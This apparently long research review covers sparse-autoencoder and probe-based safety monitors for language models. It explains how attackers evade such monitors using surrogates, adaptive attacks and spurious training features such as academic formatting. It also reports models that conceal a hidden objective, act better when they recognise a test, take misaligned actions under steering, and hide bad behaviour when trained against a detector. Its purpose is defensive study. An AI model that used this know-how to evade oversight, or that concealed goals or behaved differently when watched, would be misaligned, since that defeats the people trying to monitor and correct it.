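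Lost information may not be the main problem, because SAEs with better reconstructions don't clearly make better monitors. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between 2023 and 2024 and found that the newer ones were only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels suggest in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. In an extreme example, the running average with λ = 0.9 explained at most 33% of the variance of the current activation, compared with 73% for the ordinary SAE, but was much better at identifying the subject. However, SAEs that let more features be active at once gave better classifiers, which fits the explanation that SAEs lose useful information.

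The SAE may instead retain the information but divide it so that no small group of features matches the concept of harm. The English-only "living room" feature is a small example of this. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them, though real activations may behave differently. Together, the results suggest that discarded low-variance directions explain part of the gap, probably the smaller part.

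A short list of concepts may also capture harm poorly. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued in response to Smith and colleagues that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a raw-activation probe. He would prefer a test in which people read the features' labels and decide which features the classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank eight features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top feature raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of data.

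Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied to Marks that people need to detect harmful intent, so if probes can do it and features cannot, that counts against features whatever the cause. This seems right for anyone choosing a monitor today. Marks's objection is more relevant to whether a better way of using features could change the result.

### What features offer besides accuracy

A raw-activation probe produces a score but doesn't explain it. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* proposes InterpGuard, which uses a raw-activation probe to flag prompts and then an SAE to list the strongest features of each flagged prompt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest features had a label related to safety.

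That second figure says little about whether the explanations are correct. A lesson about fraud that the probe flagged by mistake would probably activate safety-related features too, and the features that fire most strongly need not be the ones that raised the probe's score. A stricter method follows from the SAE's own equations. If w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, then

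w · h = w · b_dec + Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ) + w · (h − ĥ)

Each term in the sum except the last is one feature's contribution to the score, and the last is the part that no feature accounts for. If that last term is large, a reviewer should not rely on the list of features to explain the alarm.

Features have a better record at exposing faults in training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts fired on question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. This presumably helped the raw-activation probe too, so their results understate what the SAE contributed. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

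An ordinary probe can sometimes reveal the same flaw in a dataset as a sparse feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired mainly on punctuation but could separate human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in the dataset more often ended in a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

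They also found many errors in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Both a raw-activation probe and a single feature for ungrammatical text helped expose the errors, but the feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences. An SAE learns its features without labels, so bad labels can't distort the features, but they can still mislead whoever selects among them.

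### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The most favourable comparison comes from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability services, so it deserves some caution. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Llama 3.1 8B processes each message alongside the main model, and a classifier on its sparse features labels every token. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the classifiers only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

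Goodfire reports that the feature classifier found more of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations, including attention probes. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two decision-tree methods and used the best one for each kind of input, so the raw-activation baseline seems stronger than a default linear probe. Rakuten deployed the feature-based version, in what Goodfire calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models.

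Two other figures in the account show the value of reading activations, with or without an SAE. The filter had an F1 score of 96%, against 51% for asking Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of alarms that are true.) Goodfire also claims that the filter costs 10 to 500 times less than using larger language models as judges, but a raw-activation probe would save about as much. DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the feature classifier at marking the exact extent of each item, and better when a partial match counted.

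Goodfire was surprised that sparse features did better and offers several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Goodfire's SAE had only 32,768 features, and larger SAEs may split concepts too finely. The task was to label individual tokens rather than whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. In a test that used English-only synthetic messages, the feature classifier had no advantage.

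Detecting personal data is also a different task from detecting harm. A phone number occupies particular tokens and looks much the same whatever the user intends, so a few features could plausibly capture it, whereas harmful intent depends on the whole request. The Rakuten result is a good reason to try features for detecting well-defined items within a text, especially when the training data is synthetic, but it is weak evidence that features would detect fraud or weapons assistance better than a probe.

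### Accuracy on fixed tests

A raw-activation probe is the better default for judging whether a whole request is harmful. An SAE is more useful as a supplement, for checking the training data and investigating alarms. Even a probe with an AUROC of 0.999 may not suit a large service, because when harmful requests are rare, it can still raise many more false alarms than true ones.

These comparisons also don't show which kind of monitor is harder to evade. Smith and colleagues chose their jailbreaks for variety, brevity and their effect on the language model, and nobody had designed them to evade the probe. The more accurate monitor could have blind spots that are easier to find than the other's, and a test on a fixed set of prompts would not reveal them.

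## How do sparse features help red-teamers?

Red-teamers can look for a monitor's blind spots by checking how it weights features and picking out any that should be irrelevant to harm. Features can also show red-teamers what the language model represents when it misbehaves, or when it behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

### A blind spot in Anthropic's classifiers

One example is the academic-formatting feature that Bricken and colleagues found in their bioweapons classifier. It had a large negative weight, so it counted as evidence of harmlessness, because of a quirk in the synthetic prompts. In three of the synthetic collections, the feature fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, and a strong majority of those were harmless. This pattern was real in the training data, but any user could break it by putting a harmful request in academic formatting.

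To test how much this mattered, Bricken and colleagues wrote three pieces of text that made the feature fire strongly. They added each one to 300 harmful prompts chosen at random from the training data, which gave 900 cases. Both the feature-based classifier and the raw-activation probe gave the original prompts high probabilities of being harmful, but they scored nearly all 900 altered prompts as harmless, even though the requests themselves had not changed. Both classifiers had been trained on the original prompts with the correct label.

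Bricken and colleagues also looked for weak points without using the SAE. They took the raw activation entries with the largest probe weights, read the prompts that activated those entries most, and picked out phrases that seemed to predict harmlessness. Adding these phrases had far less effect, and both classifiers still scored the vast majority of the harmful prompts as harmful. The comparison was small, with one hand-picked set of texts from each source. The result fits the earlier observation that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its top examples a poor guide to what a probe has learned.

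The raw-activation probe was trained on the same data as the feature-based classifier and failed as badly, although the flaw wasn't visible in its weights. If a developer rejected the feature-based monitor for being too easy to read and deployed a probe trained on the same prompts, the flaw would remain and be harder to notice.

Bricken and colleagues tried one repair, setting the feature to zero and retraining the classifier. Its performance fell on the three collections that shared the quirk, but not on two other synthetic collections or on the human-written prompts, as one would expect if the feature had helped only because of the quirk. A developer who tested the repair only on the flawed collections would therefore conclude that it had made the monitor worse. Bricken and colleagues did not report whether the retrained classifier withstood the added text, and other features may well carry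 the same signal. Adding harmful prompts with academic formatting to the training data would address the cause.

An attacker can follow the same steps as the defender. Bricken and colleagues needed the SAE, the training prompts and the classifier's weights. Someone who has the SAE and the training prompts can train a similar classifier and read its weights.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

When red-teamers examine the language model rather than the monitor, they often don't know what fault to look for. In emergent misalignment, for example, a developer fine-tunes a model on one narrow kind of bad data, and the model starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. After being fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

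Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used an SAE with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the model. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation at every token:

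h′ = h + αd

A positive α pushes the model towards what the feature represents, and a negative α pushes it away. Wang and colleagues adjusted the strength for each promising feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features fires on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Most of the other nine relate to sarcasm or fiction. Labels such as "understatement" and "first person narrative" would have been unlikely to alarm an auditor, so steering was needed to show that these features mattered.

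The toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones across all the fine-tuning subjects in the study. When just 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the feature's activation rose substantially while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

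Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early-warning system, though it is early only in a limited sense. For the model trained on 5% bad data, the feature revealed that the data was contaminated, which a developer would want to know, but it did not predict how the model would act. That model did not go on to misbehave, although others trained on more bad data did. Another result is closer to a true warning. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than before, and other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

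This was a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could grade it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. They also tried ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that bring out the misbehaviour. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognise them among the others. Steering could not have shown which features mattered, because it requires a known behaviour to measure.

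Even so, Wang and colleagues report that SAEs let them make progress faster than simpler methods did. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the probe comparison, came to nearly the opposite view of SAEs in the same year. The two experiences are compatible because the teams had different tasks. Smith and colleagues had thousands of labelled examples of a known concept, so they could train a probe to detect it directly, while Wang and colleagues were trying to find out what the concept was.

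### The auditing game

Researchers can make the task harder by hiding a fault on purpose. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an auditing game, in which investigators examine a model that its developers have trained to pursue a hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the target they used, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its developers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases shared by all reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Some biases were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and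 to conceal this.

To win, the auditor has to find not just a few odd habits but what connects them, which is that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them.

Later Anthropic work gave the investigation to auditing agents, language models that question the target and use research tools on their own. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked those documents. This led to the objection that the SAE had served mostly as an elaborate search engine. The texts an investigator would read to interpret a suspicious feature were the invented documents themselves, and anyone with access to the training data could have searched it directly.

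The new experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support the objection. They trained an SAE only on generic data and gave it to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any configuration. The agent found features for individual habits, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. When the only training data the agent could search was the corpus containing the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found those documents almost at once.

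One hidden objective is too little to judge SAEs by, and this one was particularly unfavourable to them. An SAE trained on ordinary text had a feature for toxic characters because they are common in such text. It was very unlikely to have a feature for an invented study that its training text never mentioned.

### Putting activations into words

The main purpose of the 2026 paper was to introduce a tool that doesn't depend on a fixed list of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses and rebuilds activations as an SAE does, but its code is a passage of English. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser V, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A second copy, cut off at the layer under study, is the reconstructor R, which sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

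‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activations more accurately from its description. The reward doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training the verbaliser and the reconstructor on summaries written by another Claude model. The NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage, and 60% to 80% after full training.

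According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents with an NLA found the root cause in 12% of auditing game runs without access to the training data. Agents that could only converse with the target or use SAE features essentially never did. The NLA had an advantage because it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage, but an outside tester without the weights would not. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

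NLAs also invent details. The Decoder reports that about 64% of their claims about general themes are correct, compared with 24% of claims about specifics such as quotations and numbers. For one text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for repeated themes in the descriptions and distrust single details.

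These accuracy figures cover only claims about the text the model was reading. Anyone can check those claims against the text, but there is no similar reference for checking a claim that the model suspects a trap. Sparse features are less prone to this problem because a feature's value is a fixed calculation on the activation, although its label may be wrong.

NLAs are also too slow to monitor live traffic. They generate about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about half a million tokens. They are useful for investigating selected passages, while features and probes use little enough compute to run on all traffic.

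### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Red-teamers assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. A model that recognises the test may behave better, and its output may not show that it has recognised it. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that it declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios because it expected the model to recognise them as tests, even when its output did not mention this.

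Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with that model, describes an attempt to measure the effect. Researchers identified four features that had become more active on misalignment tests as training progressed, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They added six related features and four directions computed without an SAE. Each of these four was the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. They then steered the model away from each of the 14 directions, one at a time.

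| Test | Replies that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | over 80% | 0 | 0 to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0 | at most a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the first test, steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test significantly less often. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features just as strongly reduced such mentions less and produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone does not explain the result. However, Anthropic could not rule out that the directions also represented something about ethical conduct, or that steering had impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating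 files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. The researchers had also tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible.

Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the first set of scenarios and over 40% of the second. The SAE helped suggest directions but was not essential. In longer tests with many turns, suppressing at least two directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and one of these directions was the simple difference between "fictional" and "real".

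Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to measure test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned a test. It was also counted as aware in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both of which were about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be as high as 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is not clearly different from normal use.

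The measure's response to changes is more convincing. The measured rate rose in all six evaluations where the researchers steered the model towards test awareness, and fell when they steered it the other way. Making the prompts in eleven evaluations look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure can also miss obvious cases. On a blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 tokens from a reply of several thousand rarely included the relevant sentence.

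Anthropic has since begun using such tools routinely. It used SAE features to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that monitored the model during training by checking samples of transcripts for features related to deception, cheating and test awareness.

The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test seems to have shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached the level at which the readouts connect awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post also criticises the system card for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness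 changes the model's behaviour. The criticism seems fair, because a judge's view that awareness shaped a choice does not show what the model would have chosen without it.

### From clue to evidence

An active feature is only a clue to why a model behaves as it does. Besides steering, researchers can test its influence by ablation, in which they remove the feature's contribution from the activation by subtracting its value zᵢ times its direction dᵢ:

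h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

Steering with a large α can push activations to values that never occur in normal use, so it shows what a direction can do, which may differ from what it did in the case under investigation. Ablation stays closer to that case. If ablating a feature stops the behaviour while the model otherwise works normally, the feature probably contributed to it. The feature may have contributed even if the behaviour continues, since other features can carry the same information. Reducing misbehaviour in an already misaligned model, as Wang and colleagues did, also stays closer to the case under investigation, so it is better evidence of the cause than provoking misbehaviour in a healthy model.

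Interventions still rely on the researcher's reading of the feature, so the strongest confirmation comes from outside the model's activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Before one Russian reply, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples in the training data.

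A second case shows how a suggestive word can mislead. Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive. They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual SAE features influence an output. The graph indicated that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran and had relied more on that result than on the tool's.

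Such checks are less useful when they share the assumptions of the method they are checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same model family as the model they assess. A similar concern applies to the NLA measure of test awareness, because a Claude model wrote the descriptions and an automated grader interpreted them. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the grader. This confirms that the grader interpreted the descriptions correctly, but the descriptions themselves could still be wrong.

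## Why must the test include attackers who know how the monitor was trained?

Someone who wants to evade a monitor needs much the same information as a red-teamer who wants to repair it. A monitor that catches careless users may do far worse against someone who has studied it.

### Two miss rates

Let s(x) be the monitor's score for a request x, and let τ be its threshold. Suppose that a tester draws harmful requests at random from a fixed set. The static miss rate is the probability that such a request goes unflagged:

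static miss rate = P[ s(x) ≤ τ ]

An attacker doesn't have to use the wording in the test set. Let R(x) contain every version of x that is within the attacker's reach and would still obtain the same harmful help, including x itself. The adaptive miss rate is the probability that at least one of these versions goes unflagged:

adaptive miss rate = P[ s(x′) ≤ τ for some x′ in R(x) ]

Because R(x) includes x, the adaptive miss rate can never be lower than the static one. The versions in R(x) have to stay harmful. If a rewording evades the monitor but makes the language model's reply useless, the attacker has gained nothing, so a tester has to check the reply as well as the monitor's score.

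An attacker's skill, time and knowledge determine which unflagged versions they can find, so a monitor has a different adaptive miss rate for each kind of attacker. Any measured rate is also a lower bound, because a better search might find unflagged versions that the tester missed.

The two rates can be far apart, as in the example of the invented fraud monitor. It flagged an urgent message in a bank's name, which had a logit of 2. If the school-assignment feature, with its weight of −3, also reaches 1, the logit falls to −1 and the monitor raises no alarm, though the request is the same in substance. A value of 0.7 would be enough, since 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1. If no request in the test set mentions school, the monitor could have a static miss rate near zero and still miss almost everything from an attacker who knows about that feature.

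Moving the threshold does not solve this, because the disguised request has the same logit, −1, as the harmless urgent note to a landlord. Any threshold that catches one also flags the other. Removing the school feature would stop the disguise from working, but the monitor would then flag the teacher preparing a lesson about fraud. Better training data would help, but only with correlations that somebody has noticed.

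An attacker can predict such a weakness without seeing the weights. Anyone who has read the training examples knows that assignment wording appeared mostly in the harmless examples, and can expect most classifiers trained on them to score text containing it as less harmful. Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers had this kind of flaw, and the same added text defeated both the feature-based version and the raw-activation probe.

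### What the attacker may know

Attackers can have several kinds of knowledge about a monitor:

| What the attacker has | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the monitor | Any evasion is luck, as in a static test |
| The method | A general idea of what the monitor reads and how it combines it |
| The training data | Which harmless-looking traits probably lower the score, and the means to train a similar monitor |
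| The monitor's answers | Confirmation of which attempts it missed |
| The weights | The exact score of any exchange the attacker can reproduce, without contacting the provider |

These kinds of knowledge do not always build on one another. A user who receives a refusal learns the monitor's output, or at least gets a hint of it, without knowing anything about its training. Someone with the training data can train a substitute, usually called a surrogate, to approximate the monitor's outputs. Builders of feature-based monitors often reveal a good deal from the start because they use public language models, SAEs and collections of harmful prompts.

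*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes a probe that reads activations during a model's reply, and its tests suggest how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. On a Llama model, the probe caught every attack of two kinds that targeted its general design. When the attacker could also use the probe's score to choose among attacks, the probe caught only 65%, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

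In another attack on the Llama model, the probe stopped every attempt, but it also stopped every harmless conversation of the same form. It had apparently learned to recognise the form rather than the harm. A high detection rate under attack therefore means little without the false-positive rate for harmless text of the same form.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this as "the enemy knows the system". A key is short and few people need to have it, so it is easier to keep secret than a design that many people know. It is also much easier to replace if it leaks.

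Researchers working on image classifiers came to a similar rule after repeated failures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many published defences stopped existing attacks but failed against attacks designed specifically for them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines that asked researchers to test each defence against attackers who know how it works. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which shows that a weak adaptive attack can be as falsely reassuring as a static test.

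The same thing happens in privacy research. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) looks at whether an attacker can tell if particular data went into training. One defence removed selected tokens and cut a naive attacker's AUROC to 0.548, barely better than guessing. An attacker who adapted to the defence could use other signs of the data that remained, and reached 0.694.

Some recent detectors follow Kerckhoffs's principle closely. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who knows the detector's whole architecture and lacks only a secret string of bits. An ordinary feature-based monitor has no equivalent of that string. Its operator can hide the weights, but an attacker can train a surrogate on similar data, and the surrogate will probably make many of the same mistakes.

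Few users are likely to know how a monitor was trained, so a static test can be a reasonable guide for a developer who wants to reduce ordinary misuse. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful requests in a static test and 90% in an adaptive one. If informed attackers send 5% of all harmful requests, the monitor misses about 14% overall. But the static test is a poor guide for the gravest harms, where the few people who make the effort may matter most. Evasions also spread, so a user can copy one from a forum without knowing how the monitor was trained.

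### Blocking and silent detection

How dangerous a given miss rate is depends on what the operator does with an alarm. A monitor that blocks replies lets the attacker know that an attempt has failed, and the attacker may be able to try again at no cost. If each try has a 2% chance of getting through and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

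If attempts were independent, a monitor that stops 98% of them would still fail against 87% of attackers who each try a hundred times. Real attempts are seldom independent. A hundred attempts may do little better than one if the monitor catches every version of a request for the same reason, but later attempts have better odds than earlier ones if the attacker learns from each refusal.

The operator can limit the number of tries by suspending flagged accounts. With only ten tries, the attacker's chance falls to 18%. But suspensions also affect honest users. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, again assuming independence. It is therefore better to have someone review an account after a single flag than to close it automatically.

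A silent monitor records the alarm and lets the exchange continue. The attacker doesn't learn whether an attempt was flagged, and each further attempt gives the operator another chance to catch them. If a monitor misses half of all harmful exchanges, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. One true alarm may be enough to expose the account and all its past activity.

This advantage also depends on each attempt being detected independently. An attacker who finds one undetected wording can keep using it, and one who spreads the work over many accounts loses less when the operator discovers one of them. More importantly, silent detection lets the harmful reply reach the user, so it suits a fraud campaign that needs hundreds of replies better than an attack that needs only one. And if the operator closes accounts soon after each alarm, the attacker still learns what the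 monitor flagged, only later.

### A monitor with a secret key

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) presents an activation monitor that does have a key and is intended for silent detection. A watermark is a hidden signal that someone with the right key can detect, and here the signal is in the model's activations.

They call an attack adaptive if the attacker queries a monitor of the same family and uses its score or decision to create or select the attack. That monitor may be the attacker's own copy with a different key. This definition is narrower than the one in this section, because someone who only read the fraud monitor's training data and worked out the effect of school assignments would count as non-adaptive.

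Their attacker knows the original language model, the monitoring method and how the provider draws keys, and can send the deployed model any number of requests. The attacker does not know the key and never sees the deployed monitor's outputs.

The key generates a random direction u in the space of activations at a chosen layer. The provider then fine-tunes the language model so that its activations turn towards u during harmful replies and away from u during harmless ones. The measure of agreement is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones:

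c = (h · u) / (‖h‖ ‖u‖)

During fine-tuning, each token of a reply contributes one of two losses:

harmful reply: KL − λwc

harmless reply: KL + λwc

The KL term measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, so including it limits changes in what the model writes. The constant λ sets the strength of the watermark. The weight w grows from 0 to 1 over the tokens in question, because harmful content tends to become more explicit later in a reply. For harmful examples, training skips the tokens before the harmful content begins.

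When the model is in use, the monitor averages c over the reply, again giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. This takes very little computation.

The method relies on random directions being nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. In *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is below 0.02 when *d* is several thousand. An attacker who builds a copy with a different key therefore learns almost nothing about the real direction.

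Aremu and colleagues compared their keyed monitor with two guard models, Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and with a raw-activation probe. The probe used the same training data and layers as the keyed monitor, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the key. The researchers set every threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%. The table shows the share of harmful replies each monitor missed under one automated attack, run first without taking the monitor into account and then using a surrogate.

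| Monitor | Missed, attack ignores the monitor | Missed, attack uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88% | 79% |
| Raw-activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Keyed monitor | 68% | 37% |

The probe's row is the most relevant to feature-based monitors. The surrogate was a second probe the attacker had trained independently, and it was similar enough to the deployed one to raise the miss rate from 75% to 93%. So keeping the weights secret gave little protection. Aremu and colleagues did not test a monitor built on sparse features. However, a classifier trained on similar data using a public SAE's features seems likely to have the same problem.

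The guards' figures in the last column are probably too low, because the surrogate for both was a smaller Qwen guard. A real attacker could download the exact models in the table, and any evasion found on an exact copy also works on the original.

In the surrogate attack, attackers evaded every other monitor at least 79% of the time and the keyed monitor less than half as often. But an attacker who knows about the keyed monitor can ignore it, and the attack that did so (first column) went undetected in 68% of harmful replies. Judging each monitor by its worse column is fairer, and gives evasion rates of 90%, 88%, 93% and 68%. The keyed monitor is still the best of the four, but it leads the next best by only 20 percentage points.

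It is also odd that the surrogate attack did much worse than the attack that ignored the monitor. Aremu and colleagues explain that evading one random key does not carry over to another. That would explain why the surrogate didn't help, but not why the attacker did worse with it. The two attacks may have produced different kinds of prompts.

The keyed monitor had an AUROC of 0.90 on the attack that did not take it into account, but its miss rate was again high at a low false-positive rate. On three fixed collections of disguised requests, it missed between 34% and 67% of harmful replies. It outperformed the other monitors on two of the collections. On the third, the raw-activation probe missed 33%, compared with 46% for the keyed monitor.

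Aremu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how much the key's secrecy matters. When attackers had the monitor's key, the miss rate was 100% because the researchers kept only the prompts that succeeded. When they tried those prompts on monitors with other keys, the miss rate fell to an average of 37%, as shown in the table, and ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the pair of keys.

Aremu and colleagues then gave the attacker four surrogates with different keys. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates produced a harmful reply that evaded all four, and 6 of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a fifth monitor whose key the attacker did not have, about the same rate as with one surrogate. They suspect that the remaining evasions come from replies that barely activate the watermark under any key. If so, replies that had already evaded four monitors should have evaded the fifth more often than average.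 With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, which is too wide to tell whether they did.

These results cover attackers with moderate resources. The adaptive search took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor, and a determined group could use far more computing power. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can see the deployed monitor's answers, so the results do not cover most uses in which the monitor blocks replies. Other language models judged what was harmful, so the reported rates may reflect those models' blind spots.

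### What a secret direction costs

The monitor changes the model it protects. On seven standard tests of ability, the watermarked model scored between 0.1 percentage points higher and 2.2 points lower than the original, with the largest drop in programming. Replacing a leaked key requires fine-tuning the model again, which took about four hours on one graphics processor for a model with 7 billion parameters but would take much longer for a frontier model.

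For anyone who chose sparse features because they are readable, the greater drawback is that u has no meaning of its own. A reviewer can see that the activations turned towards u, but not whether the cause was an impersonated bank, a dangerous recipe or a quirk of the training data. Human-readable features do have meaning, but they represent patterns that the model learned from its data, so other people can find the same patterns by studying the same model.

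A provider can restore some of the meaning by assigning a separate secret direction to each of its policies and checking which one the activations match best. Aremu and colleagues tried this with 20 fictional people whose private details they had trained the model to remember. When the model disclosed a detail, the monitor identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. In a separate test of detection, it caught about 80% of disclosures at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Exact secrets are easier to detect than harmful intent, and the reviewer learns the category but not the reasons for it. An operator could run an SAE on the flagged replies to look for reasons, but would first have to check that the SAE still fits the model's activations after fine-tuning.

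### When the monitored model is the adversary

A human attacker can usually change only the request. Training changes the model itself, and with it the activations that the monitor reads. Suppose that a developer trains a model to maximise

r − βs

where r is the reward for doing the task, s is the monitor's score, and β is a positive constant. The model can earn more by giving up the bad behaviour. It can also earn more by continuing it in a way that the monitor scores as harmless. Both changes reduce s equally well, so the outcome depends on which is easier for training to find. The model needs no intention to deceive for concealment to result.

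Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, and others have found that training a model against a detector can make it either behave better or conceal bad behavior, depending on the detector and how the training uses it.

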